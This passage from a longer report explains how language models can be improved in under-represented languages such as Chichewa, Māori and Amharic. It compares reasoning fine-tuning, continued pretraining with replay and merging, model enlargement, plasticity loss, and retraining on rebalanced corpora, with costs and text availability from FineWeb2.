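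Retrieval instead supplies facts in the prompt, using a search program to find relevant documents. If the rules for inheriting grazing land are in a district office's files, the model could answer a question about them even though no page in its corpus mentioned them. This works only if someone has digitised the files, the search program can handle the language and the model can read it well enough. The retrieved documents also leave less room in the prompt for other text, especially in a language like Amharic that needs many tokens. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model needs the document again for the next question about the rules.

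### Teaching a model to reason in 60 languages

The best case for late correction so far comes from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, usually in English even when the question isn't, so a user who doesn't read English can't check it. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (September 2026), Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, with 3.35 billion parameters, to reason in the user's language.

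The fine-tuning data combined three kinds of examples. English problems with written-out reasoning taught the model to solve problems. Translations of such reasoning into 44 other languages taught it to reason in those languages, with fewer than 5,000 examples for most of them. Another 4.9 million examples in 67 languages had answers without reasoning. Training took 40 hours on 32 processors and covered about 63 billion tokens, counting repeats, which is a lot for fine-tuning.

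The researchers tested the model in 60 languages on six sets of questions. It reasoned in the user's language at least 93% of the time on each set. They compared it with a version trained the same way, except that all its reasoning was in English. The table shows results for five of the six sets, averaged over languages other than English.

| Test | Score when trained to reason in English | Score when trained to reason in the user's language | Reasoning in the user's language |
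|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced maths | 18.6 | 11.1 | 94.9% |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 | 95.2% |
| Following instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 | 96.8% |
| Everyday common sense | 72.3 | 70.7 | 98.3% |
| Cultural questions | 42.6 | 39.8 | 93.8% |

The loss in score was also small on the sixth test, school arithmetic. Advanced maths was the exception, with a score 40% lower. Forcing a model to reason in another language without this training worked less well. When the researchers began Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning with a phrase in the user's language, the Alibaba model mostly continued in that language, but its scores fell by about 12 points in both advanced maths and writing.

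In smaller experiments, models sometimes reasoned in the user's language even when the training data had no reasoning examples in it. On arithmetic problems in such languages, models trained to reason in one language besides English did this in 14% of cases. Training on ten languages raised the figure to 60% without lowering accuracy. In a separate test, increasing the share of examples without reasoning from zero to a tenth of the training mix raised the model's use of the user's language from 46% to 89% and its arithmetic accuracy from 49% to 67%.

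Mofakhami and colleagues also tested whether the order of training matters. They compared three approaches: mixing all the data from the start, training a model to reason in English first and adding other languages later, and training separate models for different regions and merging them by averaging their parameters. Mixing gave the best balance between accuracy and reasoning in the user's language. The merged model was the most accurate but usually went back to English. Even in the languages of its training examples, it reasoned in the user's language in only 59%, 17% and 49% of cases on three tests, while the mixed model did so in 99%, 95% and 100%. Adding languages later kept the reasoning out of English more often, but it lowered accuracy and sometimes led the model to reason in an unrelated language.

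These results depend heavily on the base model, Tiny Aya, which already supported about 70 languages. The researchers left out every test language that it didn't support. They call a language "unseen" if it had no reasoning examples in fine-tuning, even if it was in pretraining. Sinhala, which Tiny Aya's tokenizer handles badly, wasn't in any of the tests. The base model is also skewed. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya did best in the languages with the most text and lagged behind other small models in those with less.

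The model's reasoning in Yoruba could still be unsound or badly written, since a program identified only the language of each chain of reasoning and no speakers judged the quality. The training examples were translations from English, so the model may have learned English ways of approaching a problem. It may also switch back to English unless the prompt tells it to think in the user's language.

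### Drawing out knowledge or supplying it

Cohere's base model could largely solve problems and write in dozens of languages already, and fine-tuning taught it to do both together. Fine-tuning is well suited to this because a few thousand examples per language can be enough to change how a model responds, but they can't supply a language's vocabulary, its dialects or the facts recorded only in it.

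Sahu and colleagues criticise much work on cultural bias for assuming that the knowledge is already in the model and only needs to be drawn out. An experiment in *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) suggests that this assumption is wrong for some languages. The researchers fine-tuned two models in seven languages that the models had barely seen, including Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and compared the standard loss, −log p, with a simpler one, −p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Under −p, the push towards the correct token is p times as strong, so a token with a probability of 0.9 gets almost the same push as before, but one with a probability of 0.01 gets a hundredth of it. This means the simpler loss mostly reinforces what a model already finds likely. It did much worse than the standard loss in all seven languages with both models, as one would expect if the models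 had little knowledge to reinforce.

An auditor with query access can look for the same difference. If the model answers a failed question correctly once it is translated into English, as often happened with Bengali, fine-tuning may be enough to fix the failure. If translation doesn't help, the auditor can put the right document in the prompt. A model that then succeeds can read the language and probably lacks the fact. If it can't follow the document, it needs to learn more of the language, which takes far more text than a typical fine-tuning set contains.

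## How far does continued pretraining on the missing languages go?

Continued pretraining can supply that much text, typically hundreds of millions or billions of tokens.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose a base model, preferably one that already handles the language a little. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) present a method for languages with little text and try it on Māori and on Chichewa, a language of Malawi. To compare base models, they had each one translate 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back. Gemma 3 scored 11 on BLEU, against about 3 for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The test needs no Chichewa reference text, but it can overrate a model that leaves some words in English, because those words come back unchanged.

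The next step, which many projects skip, is to add tokens for the new language so that its text takes fewer of them. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and a new token doesn't have one yet. The simplest solution is to start with random numbers. Zheng (2026), in *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, starts from the embeddings of similar English tokens instead. A program uses a bilingual dictionary to line up the words of the two languages, then scores the similarity, s, between each new token and the English ones. The new embedding is a weighted average of the closest matches, with

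weight of an English token = e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the chosen tokens)

where a small τ favours the closest match more strongly. Suppose B's word for water has a similarity of 0.8 to "water", 0.6 to "river" and 0.5 to "wet". If τ is 0.1, the weights are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the new token starts out close to "water" and training adjusts it from there.

Zheng tested this in seven languages, including Amharic, Sinhala and Manx. It improved name recognition by 2.6% and part-of-speech labelling by 0.5% compared with random starting values. The base model was mBERT, a small, older model that labels text rather than writing it, so the benefit for a modern chatbot is uncertain.

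The developer then mixes text in the new language with replay, which is text like the original training data, and trains the model on the mixture. Zamir and colleagues trained on their mixture four times over and updated every parameter. They also tried LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources. It trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The average Chichewa score was 49.6 with LoRA and 51.8 with full training.

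The result is still a base model, so the last step is to restore its ability to follow instructions. Zamir and colleagues fine-tuned it on instructions in English and the new language, then merged it with the chat version that Google had already released:

merged model = (1 − λ) × original chat model + λ × new-language model

The formula applies to each parameter separately. If a parameter is 1.2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the Chichewa model, and λ is 0.6, it becomes 0.78. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the Chichewa score rose from 36.9 at λ = 0 to a peak of 51.7 at λ = 0.7. The English score was highest at λ = 0.3, and the value finally chosen was 0.6.

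Merging also brought back some of Google's safety training. On ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, the original chat model scored 81, the unmerged Chichewa model 42 and the merged one 78. All the safety tests were in English, so they don't show how the merged model behaves in Chichewa.

### Choosing the replay text

Replay protects more than the old languages. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained models on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, using up to 4.7 billion tokens of each. One version of the training text was 20% English, and the other had no English. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions written in the new language.

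| Base model and new language | Before training | Trained with English | Trained without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 27.4% | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 29.5% | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 42.2% | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 42.3% | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 32.5% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 26.7% | 30.8% | 26.9% |

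Leaving out English reduced the gain every time, although the scores stayed above those of the base model. But on a set of Basque maths problems, Llama 2 7B fell from 2.4% to 1.9% when trained without English, and rose to 9.6% when trained with it. Both versions predicted ordinary Basque text about equally well, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the damage.

Elhady and colleagues traced the problem to the loss of a skill that isn't specific to any language. They gave the models short puzzles such as "85, 24, 63: 85", where the examples imply a rule (here, pick the largest number) and the model must apply it to a new list. Llama 2 7B solved 45% of these before continued pretraining. When the training data included no English, its score fell almost to zero in the first few steps and recovered only to 20%. With English included, it ended at 43%. The multiple-choice tests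 also relied on examples in the prompt, so a model that had lost this skill could fail a question even if it had the knowledge to answer correctly.

Most of the damage happened early. Without English, the parameters moved further in the first ten steps than in the entire run with English. Using English for only the first tenth of training worked about as well as using it throughout. Repeatedly averaging the parameters with their earlier values, which slows the changes and needs no English, also worked about as well.

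Ideally, replay would be a sample of the original training data in its original proportions. Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) could do almost exactly that in *OPENSEAL*, drawing a quarter of their training text from the published training data of their base model, OLMo 2. But Gemma 3 supports more than 140 languages, and Google hasn't published how much text it used in each. Someone adapting it doesn't know which languages to replay or how heavily, and estimates from a tokenizer are far too coarse to help with small languages. They may make the model worse at a language it had learned by leaving that language out, or waste training by replaying one it never learned.

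Zamir and colleagues replayed only English text, from a public web collection. Their Chichewa model kept its English but got worse in many other languages, and they relied on merging to recover those. A public substitute for the original pretraining data seems good enough for preserving English alone. Elhady and colleagues also used a public collection in place of Llama 2's undisclosed data, and it preserved most of the model's puzzle-solving ability when the new language was Basque. It worked less well for Arabic and Indonesian, where the puzzle score fell from 45% to about 32% even with English in the mixture.

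### What Chichewa and Māori gained

The BYOL mixtures were small by the standards of pretraining, with about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. A third of each was English. Another third was web text in the language that a large language model had rewritten to be clearer and fuller. The rest was English educational text translated into the language by a commercial program. The table gives the base models' average scores on tests in each language before and after training.

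| Model size | Chichewa before | Chichewa after | Māori before | Māori after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 32.0 | 39.2 | 30.3 | 37.7 |
| 4 billion parameters | 40.0 | 51.8 | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| 12 billion parameters | 50.7 | 57.3 | 44.9 | 51.8 |

In both languages, the adapted model with 4 billion parameters beat the original with 12 billion. Not every score improved, though. The largest Māori model, for example, fell from 58 to 52 on school arithmetic.

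The averages may overstate the gains, because most of the tests were machine-translated, which could favor a model trained on machine-translated text. In Chichewa, the middle-sized base model gained an average of 12 points on nine machine-translated tests, but 4.5 and 7.2 points on the two human-translated ones. The chat versions didn't show this pattern, though, and the middle-sized one improved most on a human-translated test.

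Zamir and colleagues also measured how much each component added. Training on unedited Chichewa pages alone raised the middle-sized model's score from 40.0 to 48.8, about three quarters of the total gain. Rewriting the pages added 0.7 points, English replay 0.2, and translated text 2.2. English replay mattered much less than it had for Llama 2 in Basque, which could be because Gemma 3 already had some ability in Chichewa or because the run was much shorter. Elhady and colleagues likewise found that English helped least when the base model already predicted the new language well.

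The Chichewa pages came from FineWeb2, which draws on Common Crawl, so Gemma 3 may already have trained on some of them. If it had, part of the improvement came from giving more weight to text already in its training data rather than from new text. Nobody outside Google can check this. The improvement is useful to Chichewa speakers either way, but its cause matters for deciding whether a language needs more documents or just a larger share of training.

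### Learning from translated sentences

Nguyen and colleagues instead tested training text that pairs English sentences with translations into ten languages, including Lao, Tamil, Indonesian and Chinese. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on five mixtures of 10 billion tokens each, all with the same share of replay. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation.

| Training text besides replay | From English | Into English |
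|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Translated pairs first, then ordinary text | 19.0 | 20.9 |
| Ordinary text first, then translated pairs | 22.7 | 26.6 |
| Both mixed together | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| Translated pairs only | 24.1 | 26.2 |

They then used only translated pairs and replay to train OpenSeal, a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on 34.7 billion tokens took 180 hours on eight processors and cost under $12,000. OpenSeal scored 31.1 when translating from English, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary text scored 24.2. When the researchers replaced the non-English half of each pair with unrelated text in the same language, the score fell to 22.0. The gain therefore came from pairing text with its translation, not just from having both languages side by side.

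It is less clear that OpenSeal learned much beyond translation. On two of the three reasoning tests, it did no better than the model trained on ordinary text. It scored higher on the third, but that test covered only English and Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test local knowledge or longer writing, where sentence pairs seem least likely to help.

OpenSeal also did worst where pairs were scarce. In translation from English, it matched on average Sailor2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. But Sailor2 did better in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the three languages with the fewest pairs, and worse in the other seven. In Burmese, Sailor2 scored 15.8 and OpenSeal scored 9.3. Sailor2 started from a multilingual model, so its larger corpus may not be the only reason it did better in these three languages.

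The team kept OLMo 2's tokenizer, which suits some of these languages poorly. For example, the Tamil sentences took 3.7 billion tokens, while their English translations took 0.7 billion.

### Enlarging the model first

Adding languages to a small model can overfill it, as the curse of multilinguality implies. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, tried enlarging the model before adapting it. Their method doubles the width of each layer in a way that initially leaves the output unchanged. Every input x now arrives twice, and two new weights replace each old weight w:

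(w/2 + η) × x + (w/2 − η) × x = w × x

If w is 0.6 and η is 0.05, the new weights are 0.35 and 0.25, which still add up to 0.6. The offset η lets the two copies develop separately once training resumes.

The researchers built an English model with 180 million parameters and adapted it to twelve languages, from Swedish with 64 billion tokens to Northern Sámi with 75 million. They compared keeping the model at its original size, enlarging it to 572 million parameters just before training on the new language, and enlarging it earlier, with some further English training before the new language. All three approaches used the same text.

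Enlarging the model usually helped. When the new language had plenty of text, it was more efficient to train the enlarged model directly on that language than to include the extra English stage. For some of the languages with the least text, such as Northern Sámi, Shona and Zulu, skipping the English stage gave worse results, probably because there was too little text to make use of the new parameters. When one model learned all twelve languages together, the two ways of enlarging it worked about equally well, and both generally did better than the original-size model on longer passages. All the multilingual versions became somewhat worse at English.

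On most of the new languages, these small models matched or beat general multilingual models with 4 billion parameters. But the tests measured how well a model predicts text and whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, so a model could do well on both while knowing very little about subjects such as Shona history. Glocker and colleagues also didn't test larger models. Doubling the width of a larger model would increase the compute needed for every later answer.

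### Does a long first training make later changes harder?

The order of training may also limit late corrections. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining, using the same instructions for each. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning.

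Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more fragile. When they added the same amount of random noise to models with 15 to 90 million parameters, the ones that had trained longer lost more performance. Beyond some point, this extra damage outweighs the gains from further pretraining. They found no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, and none of their experiments taught a model a new language.

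*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) provides a more direct test. Plasticity is a model's ability to learn from new data, as distinct from its ability to remember old data. The researchers trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. Most of the models at first learned Vietnamese faster with more training on the other languages, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The three smallest models also slowed down when trained on a constant mix of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages weren't the only cause.

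Larger models held out longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted this law for when the decline begins:

number of 5-billion-token blocks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. With their unrounded exponent of 0.8269, it gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The larger model lasts five times as long with seven times as many parameters, so scale delays the decline without preventing it. But a model with 7 billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of any they tested. They also call the effect relatively small, and the affected models could still learn Vietnamese.

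Results from adapting existing models suggest that this loss isn't a serious obstacle yet. Springer and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, past the point where the law would predict a decline. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B still gained 13 points in Basque when Elhady and colleagues trained it further with English replay. A version with less pretraining might have gained more, but nobody has made that comparison.

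If late training is harder, a developer could add the scarce text before pretraining ends. Mixing specialised text into a late part of the original run is called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) tested this with computer code as the specialised text, varying when it was added and how much, in models with 70 and 160 million parameters. In a run of 128 billion tokens, a mixture with 80% code gave the best results on code if it was introduced early. When introduced after 105 billion tokens, it did much worse than a mixture with 10% code.

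Liu and colleagues studied code, which isn't a human language, and their models were tiny. Training heavily on a new language late has also worked in larger models. New-language text made up two thirds of the BYOL mixtures and 80% of the Basque one, both used long after the base models' pretraining had ended. One possible reason this works is that continued pretraining usually begins by making the training steps larger again, whereas they are very small late in an ordinary run. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that adding a language earlier would be better, but it is weaker evidence that adding it late is useless.

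They also found that models that kept general text in the training mixture did better on code and forgot less than models that switched to code alone. The models that kept general text started on code much earlier, which may explain part of their lead, but they were trained on only about half as much code.

### How much it can rebalance

Continued pretraining can rebalance a finished model's languages to some extent, even if the total amounts of text remain very unequal. OLMo 2 had trained on 4 trillion tokens before Nguyen and colleagues added 17 billion in the ten new languages, or about 0.4% of the combined total. The resulting model rivaled models built specifically for Southeast Asia, at least in translation. Text that comes last in training has an influence far beyond its share, which is also why there is such a risk that the model will forget what it learned earlier.

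How far continued pretraining goes depends first on how much text exists in the language. As a rule of thumb, Zamir and colleagues consider it feasible for languages with at least 5 million words in FineWeb2. If a word takes six bytes, the 5,000 documents in language B's corpus hold about 1.7 million words, which is too few. All 100,000 of B's documents on the web would hold about 33 million, well above the threshold.

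Below that line, Zamir and colleagues use translation instead. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, they built a translator from parliamentary records, news articles and children's books. Translating questions into English before passing them to a chatbot raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 11.5 for GPT-5, without teaching either model any Inuktitut.

Translated English pages can teach a model more Chichewa words, but not knowledge recorded only in Chichewa. Rewriting native pages to make them clearer could remove dialect forms, though none of these experiments checked for this. The share of Chichewa in a model's training data can therefore rise while the range of Chichewa stays narrow. Anyone adding B's missing northern documents would have to keep their original spelling and grammar.

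How much forgetting people will accept depends on the model's purpose. A school that wants a Māori assistant may not mind if the assistant gets worse at Finnish. A company with customers in 100 languages would mind, and without the original mixture it would have to test all 100 to find out what the model had lost.

Continued pretraining requires access to the model's parameters, so speakers of Chichewa could adapt Gemma 3 but not GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic can adapt their own models, and they also have the original data to replay. They can instead train a new model on a better data mixture, if they have enough text and computing power to make that worthwhile.

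## When is it better to pretrain again on a rebalanced corpus?

Training from scratch lets a developer build a new tokenizer, relax filters that removed too much, and set the mixture weights for the whole run. It also discards everything the old model learned, so the new text has to make up for that loss.

### Adapting a model or starting over

For each language they tested, Longpre and colleagues took a multilingual model with 2 billion parameters, already trained on about 420 languages, and trained it further on that language alone. They also trained a model of the same size on that language from scratch. The adapted model did better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They don't have a clear explanation for the differences between languages.

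The comparison doesn't count the training of the multilingual model, which is reasonable for someone who downloads an open one. The paper gives the length of that training as 1 billion tokens in the main text and 1 trillion in two places in the appendix. The appendix must be right, because each training step at this model size covered about 4.2 million tokens and the first 1,000 steps were a warm-up, so a run of 1 billion tokens would have ended during the warm-up.

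The researchers also fitted a rule for the amount of computing at which starting over begins to win:

C = k × N^1.65

C is the number of arithmetic operations and N is the number of parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the crossover in tokens is k × N^0.65 / 6.

The paper also prints two different values for k. With the value in the main text, 1,113,708, the crossover for a model with 2 billion parameters is at about 206 billion tokens, which is inside the observed range. With the value in a figure caption, 10,283,128, it is at about 1.9 trillion, nearly seven times the top of that range. The smaller value is almost certainly correct. It implies a crossover at about 130 billion tokens for 1 billion parameters and 510 billion for 8 billion, so larger models need more text before pretraining again becomes the better choice.

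At these sizes, finding enough text is much harder than getting enough computing power. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 206 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1.7 times as many as OpenSeal needed. OpenSeal, a translation-trained model, cost under $12,000, so at the same price per operation this run would cost about $20,000.

### Which languages have enough text

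The table uses the word counts in *FineWeb2* and assumes 1.5 tokens per word. The last two columns show how many times a model would have to train on all the text in a language to reach each end of the crossover range.

| Language | Words | Approximate tokens | Readings to reach 144 billion tokens | Readings to reach 283 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 589 billion | 883 billion | under 1 | under 1 |
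| French | 221 billion | 331 billion | under 1 | under 1 |
| Portuguese | 110 billion | 164 billion | under 1 | 1.7 |
| Indonesian | 60 billion | 90 billion | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Standard Arabic | 33 billion | 49 billion | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Hindi | 11 billion | 17 billion | 9 | 17 |
| Bengali | 6.2 billion | 9.2 billion | 16 | 31 |
| Telugu | 0.89 billion | 1.3 billion | 108 | 212 |
| Swahili | 0.57 billion | 0.85 billion | 169 | 331 |
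| Amharic | 0.24 billion | 0.36 billion | 400 | 786 |

Besides English, which the dataset excludes, only Russian, Chinese, Japanese, German, Spanish and French have enough text to reach the top of the range without repetition. Italian and Portuguese have enough to reach only the bottom.

A different number of tokens per word wouldn't change the result for small languages. At three tokens per word, it would still take 84 passes through the Swahili text to reach 144 billion tokens, and splitting the same text into more tokens adds no content.

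Repeating the same text in training can't close gaps of this size. Under the repetition formula from earlier, with λ at 0.1, unlimited repetition makes a text worth at most 11 times its length. For Bengali that is about 102 billion tokens, still below the crossover range. The Hindi text could be worth 184 billion tokens, but only about 50 billion if λ is 0.5.

The crossover rule does not account for repeated training data, and it is based on languages with plenty of text. According to Longpre and colleagues, each language in the comparison except English made up 1.4% of the multilingual model's training, about twice Swahili's 0.72%. Nobody has shown that a Swahili model trained from scratch would overtake an adapted one. Such a model would also lose the benefit of training on other languages.

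These counts also depend on who collected the text. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 125 billion unique tokens of Chinese, too few to reach the crossover, while FineWeb2 has 544 billion words. A company with its own crawler and licensed books may have more in every language, but it would need about 170 times as much Swahili as FineWeb2 has to reach even the bottom of the range without repeating text.

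### The cost of adding languages

Most large developers want one model that handles many languages, so they would retrain on a mixture. Longpre and colleagues used their law for the curse of multilinguality to calculate what it costs to multiply the number of languages by r without making the model worse at any of the existing ones:

parameters multiply by r^(φ/α)

total training tokens multiply by r^(1 + ψ/β)

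computing multiplies by r^(1 + φ/α + ψ/β), or about r^0.97

The exponents come from that law. Languages share the model's limited parameters, which hurts performance on each one, but training on one language also improves performance on others. These effects nearly cancel, so the compute required grows almost in proportion to the number of languages.

Covering four times as many languages equally well takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text, so training takes about 3.8 times the computing. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens in 25 languages, would need 2.8 billion parameters and 2.74 trillion tokens to cover 100 languages. Each language would get 27 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, because what the model learns from one language helps it with others. The larger model would also need about 1.4 times as much computing for every answer.

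A large company could afford this, but it couldn't easily find enough text. Because the law assumes equal shares and no repetition, the example requires 27 billion tokens of unrepeated text in each of 100 languages. At 1.5 tokens per word, only English and 26 of the languages in FineWeb2 have that much. Amharic, one of the dataset's 80 largest languages, has about one seventy-fifth of the required amount.

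### Do languages need equal shares?

A developer who retrains can't give every language equal amounts of fresh text, but equal shares may not be the best mixture anyway. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) varied the share of English in the training data of multilingual models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters.

With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising English to about 40% of the mixture had little effect on the loss in the other languages, but raising it further made the loss worse. With the other languages fixed at 90 billion tokens and English added on top, English could make up even 60% of the mixture without harming performance in the other languages. The amount of text in a language matters more than its share relative to English. Cutting English therefore helps only if the developer has useful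 text to replace it.

The best companion language also depends on how much text there is. In models trained on Slavic languages, English and Russian helped about equally as long as they made up no more than half of the mixture. When they made up more than half, Russian helped slightly more. Combining the two worked best.

Foroutan and colleagues also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400, with English fixed at 40% of 100 billion tokens. The average loss barely changed when the other languages kept their natural proportions, but it rose by up to about 0.1 when temperature sampling gave the small languages more weight. They attribute this rise to noisy text in the smallest languages, and conclude that developers should focus on finding and cleaning text rather than balancing the mixture.

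This is weaker evidence that a model can learn 400 languages than it may seem. When languages are sampled in their natural proportions, the smallest ones make up almost none of the training data, so adding them could hardly harm the others. The researchers also report averages that are probably weighted by the amount of text in each language, so the average could stay flat even if the model learned almost nothing in the smallest languages.

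Rebalancing the other languages may also have affected performance in English. With 25 languages, the model trained on natural proportions scored 50.1% on English benchmarks, and the one trained with temperature sampling scored 43.2%. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from the extra German and French in the natural mixture. But the two models had almost the same loss on English text (2.678 and 2.675), so it isn't clear why their scores differed so much.

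In *Language Exposure Matters*, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) tested equal shares more directly. They trained models with 110 million parameters on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in English, Dutch and Chinese. With a third of the text in each language, the average score across the three was 46.23. The best mixture, 60% Dutch, 20% English and 20% Chinese, averaged 46.67.

Equal shares didn't give the highest average, even though the average counted each language equally. But Hwang and colleagues compared one balanced mixture with 15 unbalanced ones and trained each only once. Nine of the 15 did better than the balanced mixture and six did worse, which is about what one would expect if moderate changes in the shares made little difference. The researchers warn against concluding that unbalanced training is generally better.

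### Improving the text instead of its share

A developer can also keep a language's share the same and choose better text for it. The strongest results for this approach come from *ÜberWeb*, a report by DatologyAI, which sells data curation. The company trained 3-billion-parameter models, each on equal amounts of English and one of 13 other languages. Improving only the English text raised scores in 12 of those languages, with an average gain of 3.9% across all 13. Improving the text in both languages raised scores by an average of 16.9%.

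The starting text that DatologyAI calls "uncurated" came from FineWeb2 and a similar English dataset, both already carefully filtered. DatologyAI's process also uses a language model to rewrite pages, so some of the gain may come from what that model learned in training rather than from a better selection of human writing.

In Hindi, Bengali and Arabic, adding translations of random English pages made little difference, while adding translations of high-quality English pages raised scores by 5.1%. Improving the text with a process designed for each language did much better than adding either kind of translation.

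DatologyAI then trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Languages other than English made up 5% of the first 650 billion tokens, 10% of the next 250 billion and 20% of the last 100 billion. Together they had 77.5 billion tokens, or about 6 billion per language. The larger model did better than two models with 3 billion parameters trained with about ten times as much computing. But the larger model costs more to run, and developers often train small models for a long time to reduce that cost.

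These results suggest that a model can do well in a language with a modest share of training if the text is good, but they don't show this for a language with as little text as Amharic. All 13 languages have many speakers, and even Bengali, one of those with the least text, has over 25 times as many words in FineWeb2 as Amharic. The tests were also mostly parallel multiple-choice questions, which measure little about local knowledge or dialects.

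### Adding scarce text early or late

Retraining also lets a developer use scarce text from the start, instead of adding it to a finished model. Another team at the same company tested whether this matters, using collections of chemistry, mathematical proofs and music notation. Each collection had 300 million tokens, slightly less than the estimate for Amharic above.

The models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, specialised text (music, proofs or chemistry) made up between 0.1% and 5% of the pretraining data and was used again for fine-tuning. In other runs, it was used only for fine-tuning. Including it in pretraining lowered the final loss on unseen text of the same kind by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. For music, it also reduced the pretraining needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75.

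Even with replay, which mixes general text into the fine-tuning stage, models that had seen the music only at that stage still did worse than those that had seen it throughout training.

Another experiment, with English and Japanese, used models with 160 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The scarce material was a set of translated sentence pairs. Including the pairs in pretraining lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary text, and by about 5% when it made up only 0.1%. Early use therefore helped more when the rest of the corpus had prepared the model less, as is the case for an underrepresented language. But the models were tiny, and the test covered only translation.

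One reason early use helps is that a model can reread text more often when there is other text around it. During fine-tuning on the specialised text alone, results on unseen text got worse after about five readings. In pretraining, the models could read the same collection dozens of times. The team described this with a formula that has the following form:

loss on unseen text = A × T^(−a) + C + G × T^g

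T is the number of pretraining tokens, and the other letters are constants that depend on the specialised text's share of training. The first two terms are the loss on the training text, which falls over time. The last term is the extra loss on unseen text, which grows as the model memorises repeated text. Unlike the earlier repetition formula, this one allows a model to get worse. The team fitted it to mixtures with up to 5% music and correctly predicted that a model with 10% would start to get worse at around 70 billion tokens, after about 23 passes through the music collection.

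In a run of 200 billion tokens, the best shares for music notation were between 2% and 5%, which meant reading that data about 13 to 33 times. By this measure, the hundred or more readings that temperature sampling can give the smallest languages look like too many. But music notation isn't a human language, so the right number for Amharic could be quite different.

Very small collections worked better when the team added them late in training. With 30 million tokens of music text, adding it only in the last tenth of a 200-billion-token run worked better than using it throughout. With 3 million tokens, the model memorised the text even when it was added late. In the invented example, B's 5,000 documents contain about 2.5 million tokens, so retraining on the same documents could make the model worse at B.

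Other experiments suggest that it is fine to add some languages partway through the run. Foroutan and colleagues trained some models only on English, or on English and then three other large languages, for the first quarter or half of training. The remaining languages ended up with about the same loss as when the model was trained on them from the beginning.

Hwang and colleagues found a larger drop in performance. Their models did worse in all 15 mixtures when they learned the dominant language first and then all three together. With 80% English, the average score fell by 3.3 points and the Dutch score fell from 46.6 to 40.8. The first 70% of training in that mixture was only in English, which left much less time for the other languages. Together, these results suggest that a language can be added partway through pretraining without much harm, but probably shouldn't be left until the end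 if there is enough text in it to start earlier.

### Who can retrain, and when it makes sense

Retraining a large model only to improve a few languages is very expensive. Trinity Large, an open model that used DatologyAI's data, was trained on 17 trillion tokens and uses 13 billion of its parameters for each token. Its training run therefore took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 900 times as many as OpenSeal's. At OpenSeal's price per operation, repeating the run would cost around $11 million, not counting staff, failed runs or work on the data.

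Rebalancing is easier to justify when a developer is already planning to train a new model. The developer has to choose a mixture and a tokenizer anyway, so improving them adds relatively little to the cost. It can also recover text that it collected and then discarded. In the invented example, the crawler reached 20,000 of B's documents, but the language classifier and the filters left only 5,000. Fixing those two steps could provide up to four times as much text without another crawl.

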